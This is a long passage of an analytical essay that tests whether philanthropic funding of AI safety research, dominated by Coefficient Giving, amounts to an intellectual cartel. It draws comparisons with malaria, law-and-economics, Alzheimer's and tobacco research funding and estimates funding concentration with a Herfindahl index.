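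There is less evidence about newcomers. The extra money attracted more investigators to malaria, as one would expect from any large donor. *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2008) reports Kochi's complaint that the foundation pressed scientists to follow its approach. Testing that complaint would require knowing how grant applicants who rejected the approach fared.

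Criticism changed decisions, at least at WHO. The consortium answered the expert group's questions with new data on skin reactions, resistance and vaccine responses, and WHO added drug resistance to the criteria that countries should consider. In 2011 WHO also began to overhaul its advisory system, partly because of this dispute. The foundation responded less well to criticism. It reacted to WHO's hesitation by paying for another opinion from a committee whose chairman had close financial ties to the foundation.

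Kochi was probably wrong to call it a cartel, if the word requires an agreement to exclude rivals. The facts better fit a dominant funder and an advocacy coalition. His claim that independent review was hard to get was much stronger. Even the historians were close to the network. The IPTi Consortium paid for Cruz and Walt's study, and D'Souza (2018) describes working for a later malaria consortium led by the IPTi Consortium's founder. Both studies still report plenty of criticism of the foundation and its grantees.

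### Being right and being independent

The consortium seems to have been right that IPTi prevents malaria, though it expected too much of the treatment and of the governments that were supposed to use it. That doesn't make the 2008 review any more independent, because a reviewer who would approve nearly anything will still be right whenever the treatment works.

Invented figures can illustrate what is lost when reviewers are not independent. Suppose a treatment has a 50% chance of being worthwhile. An independent committee approves 90% of good treatments and 20% of bad ones, so its approval raises the chance to about 82%. A friendly committee approves 95% of good treatments and 80% of bad ones, so its approval raises the chance only to about 54%. Both committees may well approve the same good treatment, but the friendly committee's approval gives a health minister little help in deciding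 whether to use it.

A funder's dominance also doesn't prove that it runs a cartel. The Gates Foundation funded research on a related treatment, seasonal malaria chemoprevention, for children under five in parts of West Africa. The researchers did not form a formal consortium or set a deadline for a policy. They discussed with WHO what evidence it would need, and a new committee with published terms of reference reviewed the results. WHO recommended the treatment in 2012 with little conflict, and people involved called the process a model. Better procedure was not the only reason, since the evidence was also much stronger, with a 75% reduction in cases. But the foundation was just as rich in both cases, and only one led to an accusation of a cartel.

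For AI safety, this means that accurate warnings about AI wouldn't clear the donors of the cartel charge. Knowing who can afford to check the work would be more informative. In the malaria dispute, the German government provided the most useful check by paying for the trials that reported the skin reactions.

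## Four other networks of funders and scholars

In the malaria dispute, one rich foundation held most of the power. Critics have made similar complaints about fields where ideological donors, anonymous reviewers, famous scientists or technology companies held the power. Comparing these fields helps distinguish the ordinary habits of a well-funded school of thought from signs that somebody is shutting out dissent.

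### Olin's money and the law schools

John M. Olin, who owned the Winchester Repeating Arms Company, wanted his fortune used to defend free enterprise. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, his foundation spent more than $68 million from 1977 to 2002 on law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal rules. For example, a court deciding whether a factory owner was careless might ask whether a safety guard would have cost less than the injuries it was likely to prevent.

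The foundation paid for fellowships, professorships, conferences and research centres, mostly at leading law schools such as Chicago, Harvard, Yale and Stanford. According to the Urban Institute, the foundation's director called this the "beachhead strategy" because he expected other schools to copy the elite ones.

Olin was entering a field where liberals were already established. The standard history, *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) by the political scientist Steven Teles, describes a network of liberal lawyers, professors and campaign groups, which the Ford Foundation had helped to finance since the 1950s. Teles wrote in *Response* (2009) that politics "never starts from zero". Levine points out in *Steve Teles' The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* that liberal legal scholarship and advocacy had far more money than its conservative counterpart, especially if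 one counts professors' salaries.

The conservative funders did coordinate. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation, another conservative donor. He criticised the movement for depending on businesses and chasing short-term gains instead of competing in the universities. Many foundations took his advice, and by the 1990s they had moved money from the activities he criticised to groups such as the Federalist Society, which conservative law students had founded in 1982. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) describes this as a small group of funders criticising and changing their joint strategy.

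The foundations dropped law firms they thought ineffective, though this may have looked like a boycott to a firm that lost its grants. They kept funding schools of thought that contradicted each other, including free-market economics and religious conservatism. Teles calls this "spread betting".

Muehlhauser wrote his study for Open Philanthropy and chose the cases partly because they resembled the young field of AI risk. Coefficient Giving's *History of Philanthropy* shows that the funder also supported the Urban Institute's review of conservative philanthropy. So AI safety's main funder studied an ideological movement for lessons. Muehlhauser's main lesson was that workshops, fellowships and professorships often help a young field grow, a pattern he also found in bioethics.

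The Olin Foundation had little control over its money after giving it to an elite law school. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Influence of the Olin Programs in Law and Economics*, a former Olin Fellow at Yale recalls that Yale gave financial aid only according to need. Olin's money therefore replaced aid that the school would have given anyway, and freed Yale's own funds for purposes that Olin might have hated. The foundation was proud that 61 former Yale fellows had become law professors, but many would probably have succeeded without it. As law and economics joined the mainstream, moderate liberals came to dominate it.

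The foundation presumably had more influence at George Mason University, whose law school specialised in the subject. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that nobody there faced pressure to take a particular position either, and that the school hired liberals and moderates. An insider wrote this defence of the school, so it is weaker evidence than the whole field becoming more liberal, which Olin's staff had no reason to want.

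### What the judges learned

Henry Manne, who later became dean of George Mason's law school, started a two-week economics course for federal judges in 1976. Corporations and conservative foundations paid for it, including the judges' stay at a beachside hotel. When Manne wrote to 11 large companies and stressed what the course might do for antitrust law, 10 gave $10,000 each. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

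In *Ideas Have Consequences* (2024), Ash, Chen and Naidu studied whether the course changed how judges ruled. They measured how each judge's decisions changed after the course, relative to colleagues who attended in other years, because judges who never attended may have differed from attendees in many other ways. Manne admitted judges in the order they applied, and the course was often full, so the year a judge got a place depended partly on luck. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so judges on the same court in the same year face similar cases.

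After the course, appeal judges used more economic language and became about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against labour and environmental regulators. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison, and the sentences they gave became about 20% longer. The effect on imprisonment was smaller for drug crimes and not statistically significant. Milton Friedman, who taught on the course, wanted to legalise drugs.

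The results on antitrust, which the companies had paid for, were mostly too imprecise to show anything. The study also cannot easily rule out that some judges were already moving to the right when they enrolled, because in several versions of the analysis their votes on regulation had begun to shift before the course. It can measure only the first few years afterward.

Still, persuasion is the most likely explanation. Federal judges hold office for life and had no grant to lose, and Manne couldn't pick the ones who already agreed with him. Someone who moves toward a donor's view after a donor-funded course may have found the teaching convincing.

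Manne invited liberal economists as well as conservatives, but one regular instructor recalled that the liberals had to speak on topics "far from familiar to them". Paul Samuelson, probably the most eminent of them, usually talked about personal investments. So a list of speakers with varied politics is weak evidence that an audience heard both sides.

### The amyloid "cabal"

Most research on Alzheimer's disease has started from the amyloid hypothesis, which holds that the disease begins when fragments of a protein called beta-amyloid build up in the brain. In 2019 the science writer Sharon Begley reported in STAT, a health publication, that the hypothesis's supporters had blocked rival ideas for decades. She interviewed more than two dozen scientists who had worked on those ideas, and several called the people in charge "a cabal". The Free Press later quoted that accusation.

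The hypothesis had good evidence behind it. Some people inherit mutations that raise their amyloid levels, and they develop Alzheimer's before 65. Mice with a similar mutation lost their memories, and partly recovered them when researchers removed the amyloid. But the inherited form is only about 5% of Alzheimer's cases, and by 1991 a pathologist had found plaques, the clumps that amyloid forms, in old people who had died without dementia. APM Reports (2019) traces the narrowing of the field to the 1970s, when a few neurologists and officials at the new National Institute on Aging argued that mental decline in old age was the same disease as the rare one of middle age.

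The gatekeepers in this field were reviewers for journals and for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, along with conference organisers and drug companies. No single donor ran the field. Begley's most detailed case is Ruth Itzhaki, a molecular neurobiologist at the University of Manchester, who found herpes virus in the brains of people who had died with Alzheimer's and thought infection might help cause the disease. In 2004 she applied unsuccessfully for an Alzheimer's Association fellowship meant for unorthodox work. One of the four reviewers gave her top marks, but another rated her poorly because nobody had proved that the virus played a major part, and a third called the subject "fringe".

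Competition for grants was so tight that one bad review could get an application rejected. Suppose 30% of reviewers dismiss any idea that isn't about amyloid, and each application goes to four reviewers at random. Then 76% of unorthodox applications will get at least one hostile reviewer (1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>). A minority of reviewers can therefore block most applications for rival ideas without discussing them.

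Rejections also led to further rejections. In 2010 a reviewer marked Itzhaki down because few of her papers had appeared in leading journals, but she had trouble publishing in them partly because her subject was unpopular. In the selection-effect model, a second funder's apparently neutral standards similarly carried forward an earlier funder's choices.

Other scientists said they were penalised or threatened for departing from the amyloid hypothesis. Rachael Neve, who helped discover one of the mutations behind the hypothesis, said an NIH programme officer told her to collaborate with "the amyloid people" or lose her grants from one of its institutes. George Perry said a friend on a review panel told him that his application had failed because of his stance against amyloid. If these accounts are accurate, funding depended partly on scientists' views about amyloid, and not only on the quality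 of their work.

Begley heard mostly from people who had lost out, and outsiders can't easily tell whether their proposals were any good. Among the critics, Nikolaos Robakis had NIH grants throughout, though he said he lost others, and Malú Tansey still had two grants to study inflammation in Alzheimer's. Two leading amyloid researchers told Begley that nobody had set out to suppress rivals and that the NIH's budget for the disease had been too small. One of them, Dennis Selkoe, also said that broader research would have brought more progress. Begley concluded that the amyloid camp was "neither organized nor nefarious", which rules out a cartel in the strict sense.

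Drug trials since then have not clearly supported either side. In a 2022 trial of about 1,800 people, lecanemab, an antibody that clears amyloid, slowed decline by 27% over 18 months, so amyloid probably plays some part in the disease. But the benefit was only 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, a small gain after three decades of work. A 2025 test of the virus hypothesis found that valacyclovir, a herpes drug, did not help 120 people with early Alzheimer's, though treatment might have to start years before symptoms appear.

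Some of the evidence for the amyloid hypothesis also turned out to be unreliable. Piller's *How Decades Of Research Misconduct Stalled An Alzheimer's Cure* describes a 2021 tip about apparent misconduct in the field. In 2024, *Nature* retracted a much-cited 2006 paper on amyloid and memory because of manipulated images. This can't explain how the hypothesis became dominant, because that happened well before 2006, and the genetic evidence for the hypothesis still stands.

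Alzheimer's research eventually opened up. Quanta Magazine's *What Causes Alzheimer's?* (2022) reports that by the end of 2022 many researchers had turned to problems inside brain cells. They seem to have turned largely because one amyloid drug after another had failed, though critics had already been making the same objections for decades.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Begley's evidence depends on what people remember and are willing to say. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin looked for gatekeeping without relying on testimony. They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, typically at about 61.

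An algorithm grouped papers by topic, yielding 3,076 narrow subfields in which the dead scientists had been active. Azoulay and his co-authors compared these with 31,142 subfields whose stars were still alive. They matched the two groups through papers from the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations and stars of similar age. Before the deaths, both groups were growing and shrinking in much the same way.

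Relative to the comparison group, papers by the dead star's former co-authors fell by about 21%. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, and after five years this had made up for the whole loss. Most of the new authors had done little or no work in the subfield before. Their work was often important. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ended up in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter didn't rise.

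The timing of a star's death makes this persuasive. Outsiders' ideas wouldn't have improved when the star died, so bad ideas alone can't explain why they had stayed away. If the subfield had been about to grow anyway, the matched subfields should have grown too. The star's presence had therefore probably been keeping others out.

The stars need not have abused their power to deter outsiders. Only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH grant panel in the five years before they died, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were mostly reluctant to challenge a leading figure in the field. The most-cited stars had the largest effect, which fits that explanation. Outsiders may also have sensibly expected a brilliant rival to beat them to any discovery, in which case "gatekeeping" is too strong a word.

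The evidence of control by the star's friends is weaker. After a star's death, outsiders' papers increased by about 14% in subfields where few of the star's collaborators had served on NIH panels, but not at all where many had. The second group contains only 1,552 subfields, including the comparison ones. Studying deaths also can't establish that the panels caused the difference, because fields with well-placed insiders may differ in other ways.

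The newcomers mostly worked on the subfield's usual questions and didn't overturn its accepted views. So a field can keep out useful people even when its main findings are right. AI safety has too few subfields, and too few deaths among its researchers, to repeat the study. But a funder's sudden exit, or a leading researcher's move to another subject, could provide a rough version of the same test if outsiders then arrived with good work.

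### Company money and AI ethics

Technology companies are another large source of money for research on AI and society, and some critics of effective altruist donors work in fields that these companies fund. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) is the best-known attempt to measure this funding. It recorded which computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had ever received money from large technology companies, such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook.

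Forty-nine of the professors had published at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness between January 2015 and April 2020. Abdalla and Abdalla could determine the research funding of 33 of them, and 19 of those (58%) had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company. When they also counted student funding and past jobs, the number rose to 32 (97%).

These percentages leave out the 16 professors with too little information online. The 58% would be 39% if none of the 16 had taken company money and 71% if all of them had. The 97% could be as low as 65%, and in that figure an internship from decades ago counts the same as a large current grant.

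The companies seem to have funded AI research generally rather than singling out ethics researchers, and some of the people they funded also wrote about ethics. Of the 83 AI professors with known funding, 48 (58%) had received company grants or awards, the same share as among those who had written on ethics. On the broader measure, the share was 88% for all the professors and 97% for those who had written on ethics, but the ethics group had only 33 people, so the gap amounts to about three professors.

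The sample isn't typical of AI ethics, either. It covers four elite universities and leaves out the philosophers, lawyers and sociologists who do much of the field's work. The data also end in 2020, before the boom that followed ChatGPT, and the share could have risen or fallen since.

Abdalla and Abdalla found company ties in other places where researchers set the field's agenda. Ten of 17 position papers on AI's social effects in Nature and Science had at least one author with financial links to these companies. From 2015 to 2019, every ethics workshop at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had an organiser who worked or had recently worked for one of the companies, except a workshop on financial services that bankers helped to run.

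They don't claim that the companies meant to distort research, but argue that it could happen anyway. A professor who needs a grant may drop a question that the company wouldn't like, and repeated contact with a company may make its way of thinking seem natural. Insiders say much the same about researchers who hope for a grant from Coefficient Giving. Anyone who accepts the argument against one funder should accept it against the other, though a company has a more obvious interest in the result because the research may affect what it can sell.

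There is some direct evidence of pressure inside the companies. Leaked documents showed that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in research on certain topics. Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says the company fired her, while Google said she had resigned. An employer's control over its staff differs from a funder's control over a university, but researchers who move between companies and universities would probably notice what happened to her.

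The closest thing to an intellectual cartel in this history is the tobacco industry's research funding, which Abdalla and Abdalla use as their comparison. In 1954 rival tobacco companies announced that they would jointly support research on smoking and health, through what became the Council for Tobacco Research. The people who controlled the money, usually lawyers, refused any proposal that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. Two of the companies also worked with politicians to cut off public funding for Stanton Glantz, a scientist who opposed the industry. So separate funders agreed not to fund research that accepted a particular conclusion, and some of them tried to stop others from funding it. The Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others founded in 2016, also brings rival companies together, and the campaign group Access Now left it because it hadn't changed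 how they behaved. But Abdalla and Abdalla give no example of its members agreeing to deny a critic funding.

### Ordinary habits and warning signs

Almost any well-funded school of thought has fellowships, friendly conferences, well-placed alumni and a shared vocabulary. Law and economics had all of them, and liberals still came to dominate it. Critics who find them in AI safety have shown that donors are building a field, which the donors wouldn't deny. Funders' meetings and joint plans are only slightly stronger evidence of a cartel, since the Olin Foundation and its allies had those too.

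The signs of suppression are more specific. In the amyloid dispute, a programme officer allegedly made support depend on working with the dominant camp, and reviewers allegedly rejected people for their conclusions. The tobacco companies went further and tried to cut off a critic's other sources of money. It is a weaker sign if good outsiders enter a field once a leading figure is gone, because he may only have intimidated them. The evidence on Olin shows none of these signs, although his foundation was the most openly ideological of these funders.

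| Test | Law and economics | Amyloid research | Subfields with a star | Company money in AI ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could refused applicants find money elsewhere? | Yes, liberals had more | With difficulty, since NIH reviewers and drug companies often shared the same view | Not tested | Partly, from public funders |
| Did funders agree on whom to exclude? | They shared a strategy, but no blacklist is known | No sign of it | Not tested | No sign of it |
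| Did dissent carry a penalty? | Little sign of it | Yes, by several first-hand accounts | No direct evidence | Disputed at Google, not shown for professors |
| Could newcomers with other views enter? | Yes, and moderate liberals came to dominate | Slowly, and more easily after drugs failed | More easily after the star's death | Unclear |
| Did criticism change decisions? | Yes, after the Horowitz report | Only after decades | Not tested | Not at the Partnership on AI, according to Access Now |
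| Closest description | Advocacy coalition | School of thought with gatekeepers | Deterrence by reputation | Several funders with conflicts of interest |

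## How concentrated the money is

Coefficient Giving has a much stronger position in AI safety than conservative foundations had in legal scholarship, which they never dominated because liberals had more money. Critics and researchers have published figures for AI safety funding ranging from $330 million to almost $3 billion. The figures differ mostly because they cover different years and payments.

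### What the published figures count

The $330 million figure comes from Campos and Schiff and covers everything Open Philanthropy had granted to the field by 2023. Coefficient Giving now gives more than that in a single year. But calculating the funder's share of the total would require knowing what everyone else gave.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map of the field, the source of Sacks's $1 billion, also includes other donors. Fortune (2025) listed Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried among them. By October 2026 her total had risen to $2.879 billion, with about 71% from Coefficient Giving. That total combines past grants, projected spending and transfers between funders. Including transfers can count the same money twice. For example, if Coefficient Giving gives $10 million to a smaller fund that passes it all on to researchers, counting both grants gives $20 million.

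A database called Trace has almost the same total: $2.8 billion in more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders since 2003, according to *Announcing Trace*. The match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Manifund, the grants platform that built Trace, warns that AI assigned most of the grants to causes and may have made mistakes, and that it guessed totals for funders that don't report any.

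Davis reports in Jacobin that nearly $490 million of the roughly $840 million in grants Coefficient Giving listed for 2025 went to long-term risks. That 58% is a share of Coefficient Giving's own grants, not its share of the field's funding. The list is also incomplete, as the August edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* mentions reports that Coefficient Giving gave away around $1 billion that year.

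Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (November 2026) has the best annual estimate, though many of its numbers are guesses based on public information. It lists 13 grantmakers. Besides the familiar ones, they include Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit; the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors; the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which tries to fill urgent gaps; and Lightcone Commons, a pooled fund that opened in 2026.

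| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Share | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | – | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2% |
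| AISTOF | 15 | 3% | 40 | 2% |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 3% | 53 | 3% |
| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | |

Coefficient Giving's 72% share for 2025 could be too high or too low, but no plausible correction takes it below half. The figure includes $85 million from a Coefficient Giving fund for catastrophic risks in general, and without that money the share would be 67%. Coefficient Giving's public database also leaves out some of its AI grants. If it left out $100 million in 2025, the share would be 76%. The list omits the Future of Life Institute, whose 2021 gift of cryptocurrency was worth $665 million on paper. Adding $100 million a year from the institute would reduce Coefficient Giving's share to 61%.

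The figures for 2026 are less reliable. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for all catastrophic risks, including pandemics, and some of the others are targets that the funders may miss.

### The concentration index

Competition regulators measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share in percentage points. A market split equally among ten firms scores 1,000 (10 × 10<sup>2</sup>), and a monopoly scores 10,000 (100<sup>2</sup>). Under American merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

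Squaring gives big funders most of the weight, so a long list of small donors hardly affects the index. If Trace's 700 funders all gave the same amount, the index would be about 14. On Weiss-Blatt's figures, Coefficient Giving's 71% contributes 5,041. The remaining 29% could add at most 841, if it all came from one donor, so the index is between 5,041 and 5,882.

The table gives an index of about 5,400 for 2025 and 3,300 for 2026. If $300 million of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026 went to risks other than AI, the index would be about 2,600, still well above the regulators' threshold. Philanthropic funding of AI safety is therefore highly concentrated, and the first premise of the cartel charge is correct for philanthropy. But regulators use the index to decide which mergers to examine more closely, and a high score isn't an offence.

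Counting by donor would give a slightly different result. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to depend on Tallinn, but Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million it recommended in its main round for 2026, according to Manifund. Both men also put money into Lightcone Commons. An applicant whom Coefficient Giving has turned down can still get Moskovitz's money through these funds, because different people evaluate the proposals. This second evaluation helps if Coefficient Giving misjudged the proposal, but wouldn't if Moskovitz lost his fortune or stopped giving.

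### Philanthropy or the whole field

All these shares leave out work that donors don't pay for, such as AI companies' own safety teams, government institutes that test AI models, and some university research funded from general science budgets. Nobody has published a reliable total.

The old estimates depend heavily on definitions. When Anthropic had 164 employees, the safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and the start-up Conjecture together cost an estimated $32 million a year, within a range of $19 million to $54 million. Estimates for universities ran from $220,000 to $64 million, depending mainly on whether they included general work on making AI systems reliable. Governments could spend much more. In April 2023, when Open Philanthropy was spending about $46 million a year on AI safety, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI.

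Another $252 million from companies, governments and universities would have brought Coefficient Giving's share down to half in 2025. At the old estimate's cost of about $600,000 per safety researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI, that would pay for about 420 people. The leading companies may well employ that many safety researchers by now. The grant records therefore can't support the claim that effective altruist donors pay for most AI safety work, if that includes work funded by companies, governments and universities.

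A regulator would choose between these definitions by asking where else people could go if the main supplier or buyer served them badly. The answer varies by applicant. A university laboratory that studies how to make AI models reliable can try science agencies, Schmidt Sciences (the foundation of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive), or a pooled fund of more than £27 million run by Britain's AI Security Institute. These sources aren't fully separate. AISTOF, Anthropic and OpenAI contribute to the British fund, and Open Philanthropy paid $5 million of the $20 million that America's National Science Foundation announced for AI safety research in 2023 and 2024.

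A researcher can also take a job at an AI company, though the company would then have a say in what they work on. A think tank that wants strict regulation of AI companies has fewer choices, because it can hardly ask those companies for funding and a science agency is unlikely to pay for campaigning. For groups like this, philanthropy is the relevant market, so the 72% is closer to the right figure.

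### Where refused applicants can go

Six of the 13 funders on Manifund's list accept general applications. Together they expect to give $142 million in 2026, about 8% of the list's total. The rest mostly look for grantees themselves or invite proposals for specific purposes, as Coefficient Giving does. Macroscopic doesn't reply to most proposals, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application process for AI safety money. So a refused applicant can apply to far fewer other funders than you would expect from the total funding.

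People who need small sums probably have the best chance of getting funded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives around 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for quick grants between its main rounds, and an applicant only has to convince one of them. Their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. But small grants can still be competitive. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. The Long-Term Future Fund, once an obvious choice for individual researchers, announced in August 2026 that it was closing. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, expects to give $4 million this year.

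Some applicants may find more sympathetic funders outside Coefficient Giving. Tallinn wants speed limits on AI development, committees that can veto it, and off-switches, so groups that campaign for these measures have a wealthy donor who shares their aims. His fund supported 88 projects in 2025.

Big organisations would find it harder to replace a major funder. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood Research $36.6 million, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.3 million that year across all 88 of its grants, so it couldn't have matched that grant even by giving Redwood the whole amount.

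Coefficient Giving has also published some indirect evidence about refused applicants. In October 2025 it said that when other donors asked for advice, it could usually recommend grants that were two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spent on AI safety. Some were for projects that Good Ventures had chosen not to fund. If such projects easily found money elsewhere, these grants wouldn't have been available to recommend. Coefficient Giving was trying to recruit donors and had a reason to make the opportunities sound good, but it was also admitting that good projects were short of money.

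Small AI safety projects have reasonably good alternatives to Coefficient Giving's funding, but large projects have poor ones. This points to a dominant buyer rather than a cartel, because Coefficient Giving's size alone would explain why other funders can't replace its biggest grants.

### Two Coefficient Givings

Jack Lewars, who runs an advisory firm for large donors, argued in 2026 that concentration should be measured by whether anyone else could become a group's majority funder if the main one left, not by the number of funders. He thinks much of the effective altruist world is too concentrated by that standard. He compares Coefficient Giving to a monopsonist, the only buyer in a market, and says he would rather have two organisations of its present size than one twice as big.

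Lewars says that Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder. Manifund's figures for 2025 support this, since only Longview gave more than a tenth as much. Lewars has also been in strategy meetings where people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" This supports the insiders' complaint that grantees try to guess what their funder wants, though any sensible grantee would sometimes ask such a question about the funder that provides most of its budget.

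His other arguments are more practical. One programme officer's mistake can close an organisation, and a scandal at the main funder could hurt everyone it supports. A single funder is unlikely to be good at assessing both a $100,000 project and a $100 million one, because they need different amounts of checking and different timetables.

Lewars concedes that more funders would bring problems. They might poach each other's staff, pay for the same project twice, or hire people with identical views. It could also be easier to get a dangerous project funded. Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of misjudging a harmful project and backing it. If 15 funders decide independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 54% (1 − 0.95<sup>15</sup>). Lewars answers that there would probably be fewer than 15 large funders, and that they could warn each other about bad projects, though regular contact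 would also make collusion easier.

He acknowledges that he stands to gain from his own advice, since he sells advice to donors and manages a small fund. His test is still better than the index for judging what happens to grantees. Applying it properly requires knowing what share of each group's budget comes from each funder, and no public source gives those shares for the whole field.

Coefficient Giving agrees with much of this. It calls itself and Good Ventures "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and says other donors could correct its blind spots. As an example, it says it was slow to recognise that better AI models had made technical safety research more valuable, and that it is glad AISTOF was already funding some of that work. This is good evidence that an independent funder can make a difference, even with a budget less than a twentieth as large.

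Coefficient Giving also points out that many grantees want only a minority of their money from any one source, which can work like a matching scheme. Suppose a group takes no more than half its budget from Good Ventures. Each additional $1 million from other donors lets it accept another $1 million from Good Ventures, so its budget can grow by $2 million. Losing a smaller donor can likewise cut the budget by twice that donor's contribution. A group that can't find other donors either stays small or gives up its limit.

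These statements count against the most sinister versions of the charge, because a dominant funder that wanted to keep control would be unlikely to seek competitors publicly. But Coefficient Giving also offers to advise the new donors and build grant portfolios for them. A donor who follows that advice adds money to the field but little independent judgement.

### When FTX collapsed

Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, set up a grantmaker called the Future Fund in February 2022, which gave an estimated $32 million to AI safety projects by August. One grant gave the non-profit Ought $5 million for Elicit, an AI research assistant. In November FTX went bankrupt and the fund shut down. This was close to a natural experiment because, unlike Good Ventures' decision to leave several areas in 2024, it had nothing to do with anyone's opinion of the grantees. If other donors were plentiful, good projects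 should have found new funding.

Some donors did step in. Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups that had lost FTX money, but it also paused most new commitments on long-term risks and raised its standards, because more applicants were competing for its money. Tallinn was the main backer of Lightspeed Grants, a new fund that planned to distribute $5 million in its first round, less than a sixth of what the Future Fund had given to AI safety. Many groups that had received FTX money after 11 August had to return it as part of the bankruptcy.

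The field also became more dependent on its remaining donors. The Future Fund had been about as large as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $33 million in 2023. Without the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn were the only big sources of grants.

AI safety funding grew enormously after FTX failed, but this growth is hard to interpret. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, and the public interest that followed might have attracted money anyway. There is no good record of how many FTX grantees closed, or how good their projects were. The episode shows that a large funder can disappear within days, and that the main remaining funder may respond by becoming more selective.

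### Money from Anthropic and OpenAI

A sudden surplus of money may be the next test of this concentration. Pollard reports that Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its founders have promised to give away most of their shares, though the promises aren't legally binding, and many employees have pledged shares too. Olson reports that early employees could have their donations matched three to one. Olson also reports that the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI is worth about $130 billion.

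Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees had about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10% of that a year would come to $37 billion. According to TNW, Berger's projection of about $40 billion a year is essentially the same estimate. His projection covers every cause, and much of the money may go to medicine or global poverty.

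If 5% of the $37 billion went to AI safety, the field would get another $1.85 billion a year, as much as all 13 funders on Manifund's list together expect to give in 2026. The effect on concentration would depend on who distributed the money. If Coefficient Giving distributed all of it, its share would rise from 54% to 77%, and the index from 3,300 to about 6,000. If ten new, independent funders each distributed a tenth, Coefficient Giving's share would fall to 27% and the index to about 1,100.

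The OpenAI Foundation is the most likely rival to Coefficient Giving. Its money and leadership come from outside Coefficient Giving, and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs its work on AI risks. In June 2026 the foundation described at least $130 million in grants as nearly final, but in November it still hadn't published a list of them. Its tie to OpenAI may also put off groups that want to criticise the company.

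Anthropic's fund looks less promising as a source of grants for AI safety. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic plans to commit 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the listing price, to the fund if stockholders approve. The company will own the fund outright. It gives help for workers who lose out to AI as an example of what the fund might do, and says that research on AI safety will mostly stay inside the company.

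The founders and employees who are short of time may hand their money to an adviser they already trust. Coefficient Giving is expanding its advice to major donors, and appointed a new head for that work in October 2026. Lewars doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its spending in a year, so if donors all choose the same one, their money may sit unused. Coefficient Giving may be about to exceed that limit, if its AI safety spending does rise from $409 million to nearly $1 billion, but it could hardly do so every year.

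New donors might also be reluctant to fund criticism of the company that made them rich. The Astralis Foundation avoids this problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. Few funders could afford to copy that rule if most of the new money comes from those people.

Separate donors could also be hit by the same shock. For a strategy meeting in October 2026, Chen asked how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and their main rivals were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter thought the chance was probably above 10%. Such a fall would cut the OpenAI Foundation's stake from about $130 billion to $26 billion and shrink the Anthropic founders' gifts by the same proportion. The index would count ten donors with Anthropic shares as ten separate funders, but a crash might force them all to cut their grants in the same year.

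## How far the funded researchers think alike

The second premise of the cartel charge is that everyone the dominant funder pays shares one creed. Concentrated funding doesn't prove this, because a dominant funder can pay people who disagree with each other. Critics often call the creed an ideology, by which they may mean a belief that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, a common way of doing research, or an agreed plan for dealing with the danger. Two researchers could share the belief and use the same methods, yet disagree about whether anyone should be building advanced AI. The evidence of agreement is strong for the belief, mixed for the methods and weak for the plan.

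The available surveys and publication counts cover all AI safety researchers, whoever funds them, so they are only a rough test of whether the funded researchers think alike. Nobody has compared the views of grantees with those of equally knowledgeable people who don't take the donors' money.

### What the field's leaders believe

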